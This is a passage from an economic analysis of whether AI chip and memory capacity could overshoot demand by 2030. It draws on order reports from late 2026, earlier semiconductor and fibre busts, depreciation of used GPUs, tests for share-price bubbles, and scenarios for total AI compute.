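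Chipmakers can easily mistake such a delay for a loss of demand. If data centres normally take 100 chips a month and the power for 20 of those is six months late, buyers need only 80 a month for half a year, then 120 a month while they catch up. The supplier sees orders drop by 20% and later jump by 50%, although its customers wanted the same number of chips all along. A memory maker that cancelled an expansion after the drop would be short of capacity when orders recovered.

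In October 2026 Microsoft cut its capital expenditure forecast for the calendar year from $175 billion to $170 billion because other companies were late in delivering data centre capacity. Microsoft counts some leases as capital expenditure when they start, so a late building moves the spending into a later period. Azure's growth was limited by a lack of capacity, so the cut is not evidence of weak demand.

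TSMC checks for these delays itself. In October it told investors that it considers cloud companies' finances, building progress and power supply when it plans capacity, and that it had sent a team to the United States to look at power and construction. It still estimated that demand exceeded supply, and it expected supply to be tighter in 2027 (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*). TSMC also kept its 2026 capital expenditure forecast at $60–64 billion, up from the $52–56 billion it had planned in January. TSMC's outlook is better evidence than a chip seller's forecast because TSMC would bear the cost of idle fabs, but it can only inspect sites that customers have already started.

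Power shortages could therefore keep installed chips busy and their rents high while spare capacity builds up in fabs and packaging plants.

### The order reports of November 2026

In November 2026, while Nvidia's leadership was unsettled, several reports suggested that the boom in orders might be ending. On 8 November the company's board announced an investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence operation had targeted its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang resigned within days, and the board brought him back 11 days later.

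| Date | Report | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November | Companies might defer hundreds of billions of dollars of capital expenditure | Commentary in DIGITIMES | None of the four hyperscalers has announced this |
| 10 November | Nvidia intends to slow its chip orders | Unnamed supply-chain sources | Unconfirmed |
| 14 November | A new Nvidia chief might reserve less capacity | Unnamed executive at a Taiwanese supplier | An opinion, overtaken by Huang's return |
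| 18–20 November | TSMC is setting credit limits for customers | Unnamed industry sources | TSMC has not confirmed it |
| 23 November | Customers have not changed their orders or shipments | Cliff Hou, a senior vice president of TSMC | Stated on the record |

The report that Nvidia would cut its orders is thin. The Chinese finance site Eastmoney carried a few sentences from a newspaper, which was repeating a report based on unnamed supply-chain sources. It gave no figures and did not specify which chips Nvidia would order less of. It said AMD and the makers of custom AI chips would benefit, and that people at the custom chipmakers said their customers would take all the capacity TSMC could offer. If that is right, a cut by Nvidia would affect which companies get the chips more than how many TSMC makes. But the custom chipmakers were competing for capacity, which gave them a strong incentive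 to sound eager for it.

Hou spoke after a meeting that Taiwan's premier held with industry and finance leaders to support confidence in the economy, according to DIGITIMES's *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心 先進半導體製程產能持續供不應求* (2026). Hou therefore had reason to be reassuring, but is also in a position to know and made a specific claim that later results could disprove. Hou also expected the output of Taiwan's chip industry to grow by more than 40% in 2026, to NT$9.19 trillion.

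Hou's statement and the report about Nvidia could both be true, because a customer can plan to place fewer new orders without adjusting those it has already placed. An economist said in EconoTimes' *Taiwan Chip Executives Expect AI Demand to Hold Amid Nvidia Inquiry* (2026) that many orders for Taiwan's exporters in the first half of 2027 were already in place. A slowdown that began in November might therefore not show in shipments until the middle of 2027. Nvidia's latest published accounts end in October, before the reports appeared, so they can't confirm or rule out a slowdown.

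According to Faisal, the Chinese outlet Kuai Keji first reported that TSMC was setting a credit limit for each customer based on its balance sheet, payment history and prospects. The rumour is unconfirmed, but it deserves attention because a careful supplier would do this if it doubted its customers' finances. A customer with a limit of $500 million that wanted $800 million of wafers would have to pay $300 million in cash. Companies with plenty of money would hardly notice, but smaller designers of custom chips might have to order less. Ordering more than needed would also become more expensive.

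TSMC already asks customers for prepayments, and held NT$234 billion (about $7.3 billion) of them in June 2026. That was roughly 12% of its planned capital expenditure for the year, compared with 2% in 2003. These are ordinary deposits, so they don't confirm the new policy.

Over the month to late November, memory prices outside long-term contracts fell by about 5% for DRAM and 20% for flash, according to *Noticias de #semiconductores de la semana 47/2026* (Garcia Garcia, 2026). Contract prices were still rising, with an increase of about 40% expected for DRAM in 2027. Buyers expected to receive no more than 70% of what they ordered, which encourages double ordering, so some of the memory makers' orders may exceed what buyers need. One month of falling prices is not enough to show that buyers have started to cancel the excess orders.

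*AI investment doubts rise, but chip demand keeps surging* (Chen, 2026) links the possible deferral of hundreds of billions of dollars in spending to delays in construction, power and permits. No hyperscaler's forecast includes a cut close to that size. Of the four, only Microsoft lowered its 2026 forecast in October, by $5 billion, or less than 1% of their combined spending. Two weeks after Chen's article, Tsao said that cloud companies had not lowered their short-term outlook for AI.

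## Will AI chip capacity overshoot? The past cases set against the present

The order reports from November 2026 are too limited to show whether the AI boom is ending. Earlier booms offer better evidence because company accounts show the conditions just before each bust. The DRAM column covers the 2006–2009 cycle.

| | DRAM, 2006–09 | Foundries, 2000–02 | Fibre, 1996–2002 | Chips, 2020–23 | AI chips, 2026 |
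|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What set off the boom | Memory shortage, hopes for Windows Vista | Spending on computers and networks | New competition law, false traffic forecasts | Pandemic computer sales, double ordering | Fast growth of AI services |
| Lead time | About two years for a fab | About two years for a fab | Long to dig, short to light a spare strand | About two years for a fab | Two to three years for a fab |
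| Capacity in use at the peak | No firm figure, but chips were scarce | 100–106% | 5–35% of strands lit | Over 90% | No firm figure, but demand exceeds supply |
| Source of funds | Profits, bank loans | Own cash, partners, some deposits | Debt, share sales, suppliers' loans | Profits, customers' prepayments | Hyperscalers' cash and debt, investors, Nvidia |
| Suppliers | About ten | Two large, several small | About 40 backbone owners | Three in DRAM, one dominant foundry | Three in HBM, one dominant foundry |
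| Useful life | Many years | Many years, but not for the newest chips | 10–30 years | Many years for fabs, much less for unsold chips | Many years for fabs, perhaps five or six for chips |
| What ended it | New capacity, weak Vista sales, then the credit crisis | Orders collapsed | Prices fell and money ran out | Buyers had bought early and built up stock | Not over |

In 2000 and 2021, chip factories were full or nearly full shortly before orders fell, so full use of AI chips today is weak evidence against a bust. Fibre networks, by contrast, had spare capacity before their bust, and carriers kept laying cable while most of their strands were unused.

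The AI boom differs most from the fibre boom in who is paying for it. Many fibre carriers had little income apart from their new networks, so falling prices bankrupted them. Hyperscalers have large, profitable businesses outside AI, although their spending now takes up most of the cash those businesses bring in.

### The case for a bust

Malcolm Penn, founder of the research firm Future Horizons, is the best-known forecaster of a chip bust. In his May paper, *The Semiconductor Growth Numbers are Insane but the Real World Doesn't Tally!*, Penn (2026) predicted a downturn "maybe this year, if not, next" and claimed to be the only analyst doing so.

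Penn argues mainly that higher prices account for most of the growth. Future Horizons (2026) reported that chip sales in the first half of 2026 were 102.5% higher than a year earlier. The average price rose 79.8%, while the number of chips sold rose only 12.1%. Penn expects prices to fall when new factories open or AI demand weakens, and sees no other industry that could afford such expensive chips or buy the spare volume.

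The average price of chips can rise without any chip becoming more expensive. Suppose the industry sells 99 chips at $1 and one AI chip at $50, and the next year sells the same 99 chips and two AI chips at the same prices. The number of chips grows by 1% and revenue by 34%, so the average price rises by 32%. By Penn's own figures, AI chips bring in 25 to 50% of revenue but make up less than 1% of units, so this effect must be large in 2026. Memory chips, however, really have become much more expensive.

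Chip prices are rising while the number of chips has grown little. Readers who replied to *Semiconductor Growth Forecasts Are Fantasy … Correction Is Inevitable* (Nenni, 2026) objected that this is a sign of a shortage, and they are right about the present. But shortages have often ended in gluts, as the memory shortage of 2017 did.

Prices could fall without capacity having outgrown demand. If average prices returned to their level of a year earlier and sales volumes held, revenue would drop by about 44%. That would be the worst fall on record, but factories would still be busy, and many chipmakers made money at those prices in 2025.

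TechInsights relies more on history. Hutcheson (2026), in *The Chip Insider®–SEMI ISS 2026*, compared the AI boom with those that ended in 1975, 1985 and 2001. He wrote that before the 1985 crash the industry had built five times as many DRAM fabs as it needed, and that most of them opened that year. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®– Risk of an AI Bubble* states, "There is an AI Bubble." Its main evidence is that AI computing grew to over $100 billion in ten years, while the chip industry took almost 40 to reach that size. Fast growth alone is weak evidence of excess, since a useful product can also grow fast.

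Others think the old pattern no longer applies. *Warning signs for semiconductor market in AI boom* (Flaherty, 2026) quotes Ben Bajarin of the research firm Creative Strategies as saying that "the semiconductor industry will never be the same". In August 2000, just before the slump of 2001, people in the industry were also asking whether the cycle had ended.

TechInsights counts 14 downturns since 1963, which gives a rough base rate. If downturns began at random, once every 4.4 years on average, the chance of at least one in the four years to the end of 2030 would be 1 − *e*^(−4/4.4), or about 60%. But chip sales fell by only 8% in the average downturn, and some downturns involved little idle capacity.

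The chip industry's dependence on a few linked customers is a stronger reason to expect a severe bust. The research firm Gartner estimates that AI data centres account for 36.5% of chip revenue in 2026, rising to more than 53% by 2030 (IANS, *Global semiconductor revenue likely to touch $1.9 trillion in 2027*, 2026). If AI data centres bought a third fewer chips, total chip revenue would fall by about 12% even if prices held.

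These customers are likely to cut back together. Wang and Chen (2026) warn in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* that some AI spending depends on demand from companies whose revenue depends on others continuing to spend on AI. For example, if investors stopped funding AI developers, hyperscalers, Nvidia and the memory makers would all lose the sales that this funding pays for. A wider range of customers would only partly solve this problem, since TSMC's many customers also cut orders together in 2001 and 2009.

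Penn's forecasting record is mixed. In August 2022 he announced that the downturn he had predicted had begun (SemiWiki), and he was right. In January 2026 he forecast 12% growth for the year, or 18% at best (Nenni, 2026, *Semiconductor Market Update January 2026 Future Horizons*). By May his scenarios ranged from 13% to 101%.

Even 101% now looks too low, because the statistics body WSTS estimates 2026 sales at $1.80 trillion, more than double those of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *WSTS Sees Global Semiconductor Sales Near $2.6 Trillion in 2027* (2026). DQIndia's *Global semiconductor market approaches $1 trillion in 2026* reported that in autumn 2025 WSTS had forecast only $975 billion for 2026, so its forecast of 44% growth for 2027 offers little reassurance.

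### The case that chipmakers are building too little

Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, thinks building too few chip factories is a greater danger than building too many. In *TSMC Risk*, a Stratechery article from early 2026, he blames the chip shortage on TSMC's low spending in 2023 and 2024. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta all said they could have used more computing capacity than they had. Thompson argues that TSMC's caution has already cost its customers a lot of revenue and could cost them hundreds of billions of dollars by the end of the decade.

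Thompson doesn't think TSMC is making a mistake. An invented example shows why TSMC and its customers want different amounts of capacity. Suppose the capacity to make one more chip a year costs a foundry $30 a year, used or not, and earns it $50 after materials if a customer wants the chip. The foundry should build only if the chance of a sale is above 60%, since 60% of $50 is $30. If the customer would make a further $100 profit from the chip, the two companies together would gain $150 from a sale, so building would be worthwhile for them jointly if the chance is above 20%.

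The foundry therefore turns down projects with a 20 to 60% chance of a sale, even though building them would benefit the two companies combined. Customers can persuade it to build by paying in advance or guaranteeing orders, as Nvidia is doing with its suppliers. But capacity with a 30% chance of being needed will probably stand idle, so companies can build too much even when everyone has judged the odds correctly.

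Thompson's remedy is competition. If Samsung or Intel could take TSMC's customers, TSMC would have to build more, and its rivals would add capacity too. Thompson accepts that this could produce a bubble but thinks the bubble would be worth having.

The fund manager Janus Henderson, which invests in chip companies, also expects supplier caution to prevent a glut. Janus Henderson's *Guardians of the AI galaxy* (2026) gives several reasons:

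- Few companies control the supply, whereas there were 18 DRAM makers in 2000.
- Because fabs are slow to build, most of the supply through 2028 was already foreseeable in January 2026. The most ambitious AI plans would need three to five times the existing advanced capacity.
- After 2000, chipmakers moved from 200-millimetre wafers to 300-millimetre ones, which have 2.25 times the area. They plan no such jump now.

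These reasons apply better to TSMC than to memory. The same three DRAM makers had gluts in 2019 and 2023, and they can add to the supply of ordinary DRAM by switching wafers back from HBM.

Suppliers have also become less cautious since January. TSMC now plans to spend $60–64 billion in 2026, about twice as much as in 2024. A reader replying to Nenni's June post wrote that SK Hynix's chairman aimed to double the company's wafer output by 2030 and triple it by 2034. Doubling by 2030 would mean growth of about 19% a year, not counting any gain from denser chips.

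Daniel Nenni, who runs the chip industry site SemiWiki, argued in January that TSMC would not build without customer agreements and prepayments. He saw no possibility of a bust within five years. But those prepayments cover only a small part of TSMC's spending. When an analyst asked TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, whether the industry could have three to five good years in a row, Wei said he did not know.

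### Why memory is the likeliest place for a glut

Memory makers plan to open several large fabs in 2027 and 2028, and their long-term contracts protect their sales volumes better than their prices. Forecasters disagree about when supply will catch up with demand. *Memory shortage to ease in 2027 before chip growth hits 2029 wall* (Chiang, 2026) reports that the Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow sharply in 2027 and thinks the market may shrink in 2029. Gartner expects supply to stay tight through 2027, and Micron's chief executive expects 2027 and 2028 to be tighter than 2026. All three forecasts are compatible with a glut in 2029.

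A memory glut alone could produce a slump in total chip sales nearly as deep as the one in 2001. WSTS forecasts chip sales of $2.6 trillion in 2027, including more than $1.5 trillion from memory. If memory prices then halved and volumes held steady, total sales would fall by about 29%, compared with 32% in 2001. DRAM prices roughly halved in 2008, 2009, 2019 and 2023.

Memory makers might still cover their full costs after such a fall. TrendForce expected DRAM contract prices to almost double in the first quarter of 2026, so halving them could undo just one quarter's increase. A steep drop in memory prices by 2030 therefore seems more likely than not, but a long period of prices below full cost is much less certain.

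A glut of AI processors seems less likely than a memory glut, because TSMC started expanding late and can use the same machines for other chips. *Chip revenue heads to US$2.4 trillion on price, not volume, Yole says* (Chen, 2026) reports that the research firm Yole expects chip revenue to nearly quadruple by 2031 while the amount of silicon shipped barely grows. If that is right, chipmakers will not oversupply the market, but their revenue will depend almost entirely on buyers continuing to pay high prices.

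### How long AI chips stay useful

Dark fibre could lie in the ground for years until somebody needed it, but Penn told Flaherty that surplus AI chips are practically worthless after four years. Investors and the companies that spread the cost of their chips over five or six years have publicly disputed how quickly chips lose their value, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026).

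The chips can keep working for longer than four years. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that the French supercomputer Jean Zay runs its GPUs intensively for five to six years, then uses them for lighter work for several more. But a publicly funded research centre can keep machines that a company competing on price would replace.

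Resale prices show how quickly old chips lose value. In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a working AI system from 128 used Nvidia V100s, chips released in 2018, and collected second-hand prices.

| Chip | Launch | Launch price | Price in March 2026 | Value left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (16 GB) | May 2018 | $10,000 | $60 | 0.6% |
| A100 (40 GB) | May 2020 | $12,000 | $1,900 | 16% |

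They fitted the prices to the curve

*P*(*t*) = *P*₀ × *e*^(−(*t*/τ)^β)

where *P*₀ is the launch price, *t* is the chip's age in months, τ sets how long the decline takes and β sets how much it speeds up with age. For the V100, τ is 48.3 and β is 2.43, which puts its value after four years at about $3,700, or 37% of the launch price. By that estimate Penn is too pessimistic. But the price data start only three to four years after launch, and the curve is too generous later on. It gives about $700 for May 2024, when the researchers paid $215 for each chip.

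The V100 lost most of its remaining value between 2024 and 2026, even as newer AI chips became scarce. Its main weakness is energy use. Cao and colleagues found that their system of 128 V100s made economic sense only where power was cheap. Their figures imply that eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips produce more than 20 times as much text from a large language model as the whole system.

Rents for newer chips have held up much better. An index of H100 rents fell from $3.06 an hour in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025, according to Crosley (2025), in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*. By April 2026, H100 rents had risen by 40%, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, tracks the median advertised rent per chip for three age groups:

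| Chips released | October 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 or later | $2.12 | $5.45 |
| 2020 to 2023 | $1.35 | $1.60 |
| Before 2020 | $1.77 | $1.06 |

The models and sellers in each group change from month to month, so part of the rise for the newest chips may come from more expensive models joining the list. The figure for the oldest group is also doubtful. At $1.06 an hour, a $60 V100 would earn back its purchase price in under 60 hours, so owners probably rent out few of these chips at the advertised price.

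The evidence supports a useful life of about five or six years while chips are scarce. It shows little about how long they would stay useful in a glut, when customers could rent newer chips cheaply and would give up the least efficient ones first.

Owners who rent out chips at today's prices may recover their money well before the chips are obsolete. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) estimates that an AI data centre pays for itself in about a year at on-demand prices. That is probably optimistic. A B200 chip costs about $75,000 as part of a complete server. If the owner rents it out for 90% of hours at $5.45 an hour and spends $7,000 a year on running it, it takes about two years to pay for itself, and longer once the cost of the building is included. Large customers also pay less than the advertised rent. Owners who buy shortly before rents fall are most at risk.

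Short-lived chips also make a glut in data centres end sooner. Suppose data centres have 130 chips, customers need only 100, and demand stays flat. If chips last six years and owners retire a sixth of the original number each year, the surplus is gone in about 17 months. If chips lasted 15 years, it would take three and a half years. But the surplus clears that quickly only if nobody orders new chips in the meantime, which would leave the fabs with idle capacity instead.

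### What tests for an AI share bubble found

Several papers in 2026 looked for an AI bubble in share prices. In this research, a bubble is the part of a share's price that investors pay only because they expect to sell at a higher price later. Investors will keep paying that part only if it grows at the rate of return they require, so the price rises by larger and larger amounts.

The usual test compares each day's or month's price with the one before:

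*x*ₜ = μ + δ*x*ₜ₋₁ + *u*ₜ

Here *x*ₜ is the price at time *t* (or its logarithm), μ is a constant and *u*ₜ is random noise. If δ equals 1, the price moves up or down at random, apart from any steady drift. If δ is greater than 1, gains build on earlier gains, which researchers call explosive growth.

Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, applied a version of this test to 12 large technology and chip companies. The standard version can wrongly indicate a bubble when prices swing widely, so theirs allows for changes in volatility. For 2022 to 2026, the standard test found bubbles in 11 of the 12 companies, while theirs found them in six. The bubbles in Alphabet, TSMC and Micron were still under way when the data ended. Sarkar and Wells found no bubble in the Nasdaq index as a whole. At their threshold, the test finds a bubble about one time in ten when there is none, so chance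 alone would produce about one such finding among 12 companies.

*Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) showed that a new technology can produce explosive prices without speculation. In its simulations, a technology raised companies' dividend growth for a time and investors valued shares correctly. A widely used test should have reported a bubble in 5% of these simulations but did so in 93 to 100%, depending on the price measure.

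They then estimated how much of the Nasdaq's value could be explained by productivity, patents and investment in information technology, and tested the rest for explosive growth. For the dot-com boom, they still found explosive growth from December 1999 to March 2000, though the evidence was weak. For 2020 to 2025, they found no explosive growth, either in the unexplained part or in the index itself.

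Chen and colleagues' method also has trouble detecting a bubble that leads companies to overbuild. In their estimates, a 10% rise in technology investment raises the justified value of shares by about 23%, so wasteful data centre building would make shares look cheaper. They acknowledge this problem and say that their result doesn't prove there is no speculation. They still found no bubble when they left technology investment out.

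Wang and Chen proposed judging each part of the AI industry separately, though they made no new estimates. They expected weaker signs of a bubble in profitable infrastructure companies than in start-ups and speculative data centre projects. Among large companies, Sarkar and Wells found bubbles mainly in the chip industry, but they didn't test start-ups.

None of these tests can show whether factories will stand idle. Sarkar and Wells date a bubble in Nvidia's shares from November 2023 to September 2024, but Nvidia's sales kept growing after it ended, and two years later its suppliers still couldn't keep up with demand. Neither of the tests that Sarkar and Wells compared found a bubble in Micron's shares between 2018 and 2020, despite the DRAM glut of 2019.

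Wang and Chen also suggest a more direct check, which is whether AI revenue covers the full cost of the equipment. For the hyperscalers in 2026, the answer depends mainly on how long their servers last.

### Early warnings and their latest readings

Prices outside long-term contracts tend to be the first figures to move in a bust. The investor Tunguz (2026) estimates that, for AI chip rentals, these prices move about 90 days before contract prices. Utilisation gives much less warning; TSMC's fabs, for example, were still full in the last quarter of 2000.

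| Indicator | In earlier busts | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Memory prices | Contract prices neared cash cost by April 2007, well before the worst of the bust | In the month to late November 2026, prices outside contracts fell about 5% for DRAM and 20% for flash, while contract prices rose |
| Rents | Long-distance fibre leases fell 70% in two years while traffic kept doubling | Advertised rents in November 2026 were higher than two years earlier for all but the oldest AI chips |
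| Nvidia's purchase commitments | About half a quarter's revenue in autumn 2018 and just over one quarter's in spring 2022 | 3.4 quarters' revenue in October 2026 |
| Nvidia's stock | Reached 143 days' sales in January 2019 and 212 in January 2023 | About 120 days in July 2026, little changed from January |
| Buyers' spending plans | Hyperscalers paused in 2018–19 | The four largest raised their 2026 forecasts from about $640 billion to $720–740 billion |
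| Buyers' cash | Fibre carriers ran out of money | The same four companies' yearly free cash flow fell from $209.1 billion to $62.4 billion |

Monthly chip sales are too erratic to be much help. Future Horizons reported that sales in June 2026 were 11.6% lower than in May, after adjusting for the length of the month. But sales had also fallen by 8.5% in March, then jumped by 22.3% in April.

Forecasts give no better warning, as the rising forecasts for memory sales in 2018 showed. In June 2026 TechInsights raised its forecast for the year's growth in chip sales from 75% to 110% (Metodiev, 2026, *Semiconductor Market Outlook*), even though it also says there is an AI bubble.

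The most worrying figures are the fall in free cash flow and the size of Nvidia's commitments. They show how much damage a drop in demand would do, but they aren't evidence that one has started. Spot prices for memory may be an early sign of one, but one month of data is too little to tell.

If orders fall, rents for AI chips would help show why. Rents would stay high if buyers were only waiting for buildings or power, but a fall in rents even for the newest chips would suggest that customers wanted less computing power.

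## What a glut or a cut in orders would do to compute by 2030

An AI chip bust could take two forms, with very different effects on the computing power available in 2030. In a glut, the chips exist and become cheap, and their owners rent them out for whatever they can get, so the same money buys more computing. If buyers cut their orders instead, the chips they would have bought are not made.

A glut tends to lead to a cut in orders, because a company with idle chips has little reason to buy more. Total compute in 2030 therefore depends mostly on how long orders stay low and what suppliers do in the meantime.

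### How a slump would change the total

Suppose chipmakers add 1 unit of computing power in 2026, and each year after that they add 2.2 times as much as the year before. That rate roughly matches recent trends. According to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, hyperscalers' capital spending has been rising by about 70% a year, and AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Together, these multiply the computing power added each year by about 2.2 (1.7 × 1.3).

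| Units added | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Total | Share of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 1 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 10.6 | 23.4 | 42.1 | 100% |
| 2028 halved, then back to trend | 1 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 10.6 | 23.4 | 39.7 | 94% |
| Nothing in 2028, then back to trend | 1 | 2.2 | 0 | 10.6 | 23.4 | 37.3 | 89% |
| 2028 halved, growth resumes from there | 1 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 5.3 | 11.7 | 22.7 | 54% |
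| 2028 and 2029 held at the 2027 level, then growth resumes | 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 12.4 | 30% |

Losing all of 2028's production would remove only 11% of the trend total, provided that orders then returned to the level they would have reached anyway. Two years without growth would remove 70%. The length of a slump therefore matters more than its depth. More than half of the trend total comes in 2030 alone, so a slump reduces the total mainly by making growth restart from a lower level.

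In the last row, the computing power added each year stays level. Since each dollar buys more computing power every year, spending would have to fall by 23% in 2028 and another 23% in 2029. If spending instead stayed at its 2027 level for those two years, the total would be 18.0 units, or 43% of the trend.

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same combined peak speed. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, three times the total a year earlier, with about 13 million sold in 2025 alone. If annual sales grew 2.2-fold, they would reach about 30 million in 2026, so one unit in the table stands for roughly 30 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* explains that the sales estimates draw on company accounts, analysts and press reports, and can't be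 exact.

If chips last five or six years, retirements would remove at most the 20 million chips that existed at the end of 2025, less than 2% of the trend total for 2030. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI investment affects the economy, assumes much faster losses of about 30% a year. Part of that loss is obsolescence, but an obsolete chip still adds to the world's computing power while it is running, so the last column below is pessimistic.

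| Stock at the end of 2030 (million H100 equivalents) | No retirements | 30% lost each year |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | 1,283 | 1,031 |
| 2028 halved, then back to trend | 1,211 | 995 |
| 2028 and 2029 held at the 2027 level | 393 | 257 |
| Spending never rises above its 2026 level | 291 | 181 |

The stock at the end of 2026 would be about 50 million without retirements. A two-year slump would slow growth, but the world would still have almost eight times as much AI computing power in 2030 as in 2026, or about six times as much with heavy chip losses.

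These figures count chips at the time of sale. If chips start running three months after sale, about 16 million of the 20 million were running at the end of 2025. With a six-month lag, about 12 million were. The older *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027 projected 100 million H100 equivalents by December 2027, compared with 116 million on the trend used here.

The current trend is useful as a baseline for comparison but probably not as a forecast. AI spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. If it kept growing by 70% a year, it would pass $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI doubts that spending could more than double every year unless AI dramatically sped up the whole economy. Growth will therefore probably slow by 2030 even without a bust.

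### Why halving spending need not halve the number of chips

Nvidia sells its chips for about four times what they cost to make, a gross margin of about 75%. If the price of a $100 chip fell to $50, Nvidia would still make $25 on each one before paying for research and overheads. Its gross profit would fall by two-thirds and its share price would probably collapse, but buyers who had halved their chip budgets could buy as much computing power as before.

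A whole data centre has less room for price cuts. If servers and networking equipment make up 65% of the cost, as at Google, and their prices all halved, a data centre that used to cost $100 would cost $67.50, and half the old budget would buy 74% of the old computing power. The real figure would be lower than 74%, because much of that equipment comes from companies with thinner margins than Nvidia's.

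Nvidia may also prefer to sell fewer chips at the old price. Suppose it used to sell 100 chips at $100 each, with each chip costing $25 to make, and that in a slump buyers would take 50 at that price or 80 at $70. Nvidia would make $3,750 in the slump by keeping the old price and $3,600 by cutting it.

| | Price stays at $100 | Price falls to $70 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | 50 | 80 |
| Revenue | $5,000 | $5,600 |
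| Profit if Nvidia can cancel the supply it doesn't need | $3,750 | $3,600 |
| Profit if Nvidia has to pay for all 100 chips | $2,500 | $3,100 |

If Nvidia can cancel its orders with suppliers freely, it does slightly better by holding its price. If it has to pay its suppliers anyway, it does better by cutting the price. In that case, buyers' spending falls by 44%, but the number of chips they buy falls by only 20%. Nvidia's $390 billion of purchase commitments therefore make cheap chips more likely if a slump comes before those commitments run out. Competition from Google's TPUs and AMD's accelerators would also push prices down.

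Nvidia's record is some evidence that it would not cut prices deeply. It paused production of some chips in 2018 and paid to get out of supply commitments in 2022. But its commitments in 2022 were much smaller relative to its sales than they are now.

### Machines and fabs that nobody orders

The 94% in the first table assumes that suppliers keep expanding through the slump, which they would have to do for additions to jump from 2.4 units in 2028 to 10.6 in 2029. That assumption is generous, because suppliers have usually cut back in past slumps, as TSMC did in 2023.

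How soon such cuts affect output depends on lead times. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Edelman and Ho (2025) of Epoch AI estimate how long a company has to wait for computing power as the amount it wants grows:

| Main constraint | Investment by one AI developer | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
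| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a fab | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| Building an advanced fab from scratch | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Upgrading a fab takes two years, mainly because the machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive. Suppose suppliers react to a slump in 2028 by ordering no machines for expansion that year. Output in 2030 then stays at the 2029 level of 10.6 units instead of rising to 23.4, and the five-year total falls to 26.9 units, or 64% of the trend. The suppliers' reaction accounts for 12.8 units of the loss and the slump itself for 2.4. The loss would be somewhat smaller in practice, because newer chip designs provide more computing power from the same fabs.

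Cancelling a new fab takes longer to affect chip supply. If a chipmaker drops plans for one in 2028, supply won't be lower as a result until 2032 or 2033, when the slump may be long over. Such a cut would have less effect on computing power in 2030, because most of the fabs that will supply it are already under construction.

Edelman and Ho use the same lead times to argue that AI investment will slow down even without a bust. They expect investors to expand about tenfold at a time and to check the returns from each step before paying for the next. Each tenfold increase adds about a year to the lead time, so the checks come further apart. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing equipment in 2025, and if that grew 2.2-fold a year, it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. With longer lead times, Edelman and Ho put that date at around 2035. Their estimate depends on how the delays build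 up, and simply adding one year for each tenfold increase would give about 2032.

Investors have not been this cautious so far. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to its president, Greg Brockman. Companies have ordered the next round of data centres long before they could know what the last round would earn. That avoids the delay, but if the returns disappoint, a large amount of capacity will already be on the way.

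### The cost of catching up

After a slump, buyers might try to make up for lost time by ordering more than they would have otherwise. *GATE* includes a formula for what this would cost. If the stock of computing power grows by a fraction *g* in a year, each unit costs more than it would in a slow expansion by a factor of

((1 + *a* × *g*)^χ − 1) / (χ × *a* × *g*)

Here *a* sets how soon rapid growth becomes expensive, and χ sets how steeply the cost rises. GATE uses values of χ above 2, so costs rise more than quadratically with the speed of expansion.

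For example, if *a* = 1, χ = 3 and the stock is 1 unit, adding 1 unit this year and 1 unit next year costs 3.9 times the price of a single unit bought slowly. Adding both units next year costs 8.7 times that price. Waiting more than doubles the bill, so buyers would probably not make up the whole shortfall.

GATE bases these values on how long fabs take to build and how hard it is to scale up specialised equipment, rather than on measured costs. The formula also leaves out idle capacity. Soon after a slump, fabs may have unused machines that could fill extra orders cheaply. Once those machines are busy again, the cost of catching up is likely to rise suddenly.

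The model is less useful for judging whether a bust will happen. Its standard version has a single planner who invests for society as a whole and foresees the results, so it can't produce a glut by mistake. Edelman and Ho doubt its conclusion that the best policy would be to invest $25 trillion in AI at once.

### Who would get the cheap compute

Five companies would own most of the surplus chips. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. They could use idle chips for their own AI research and products at little more than the cost of electricity.

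OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. Renters gain from falling prices only when they sign new contracts, and both developers have already committed to buying large amounts of compute for years ahead. A cloud company might renegotiate to keep such a customer solvent, but it would have no reason to offer its lowest price.

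Who benefits from a glut would also depend on its cause. If chipmakers had built too much while AI sales kept growing, OpenAI and Anthropic could expand cheaply. If the glut came about because investors had stopped funding OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies would be short of money just as chips became cheap. The cheap chips would then go to companies with other sources of income and to smaller users that had been priced out, such as universities and developers of freely available models. Similarly, after 2001, buyers with cash took over fibre networks for a few cents on the dollar.

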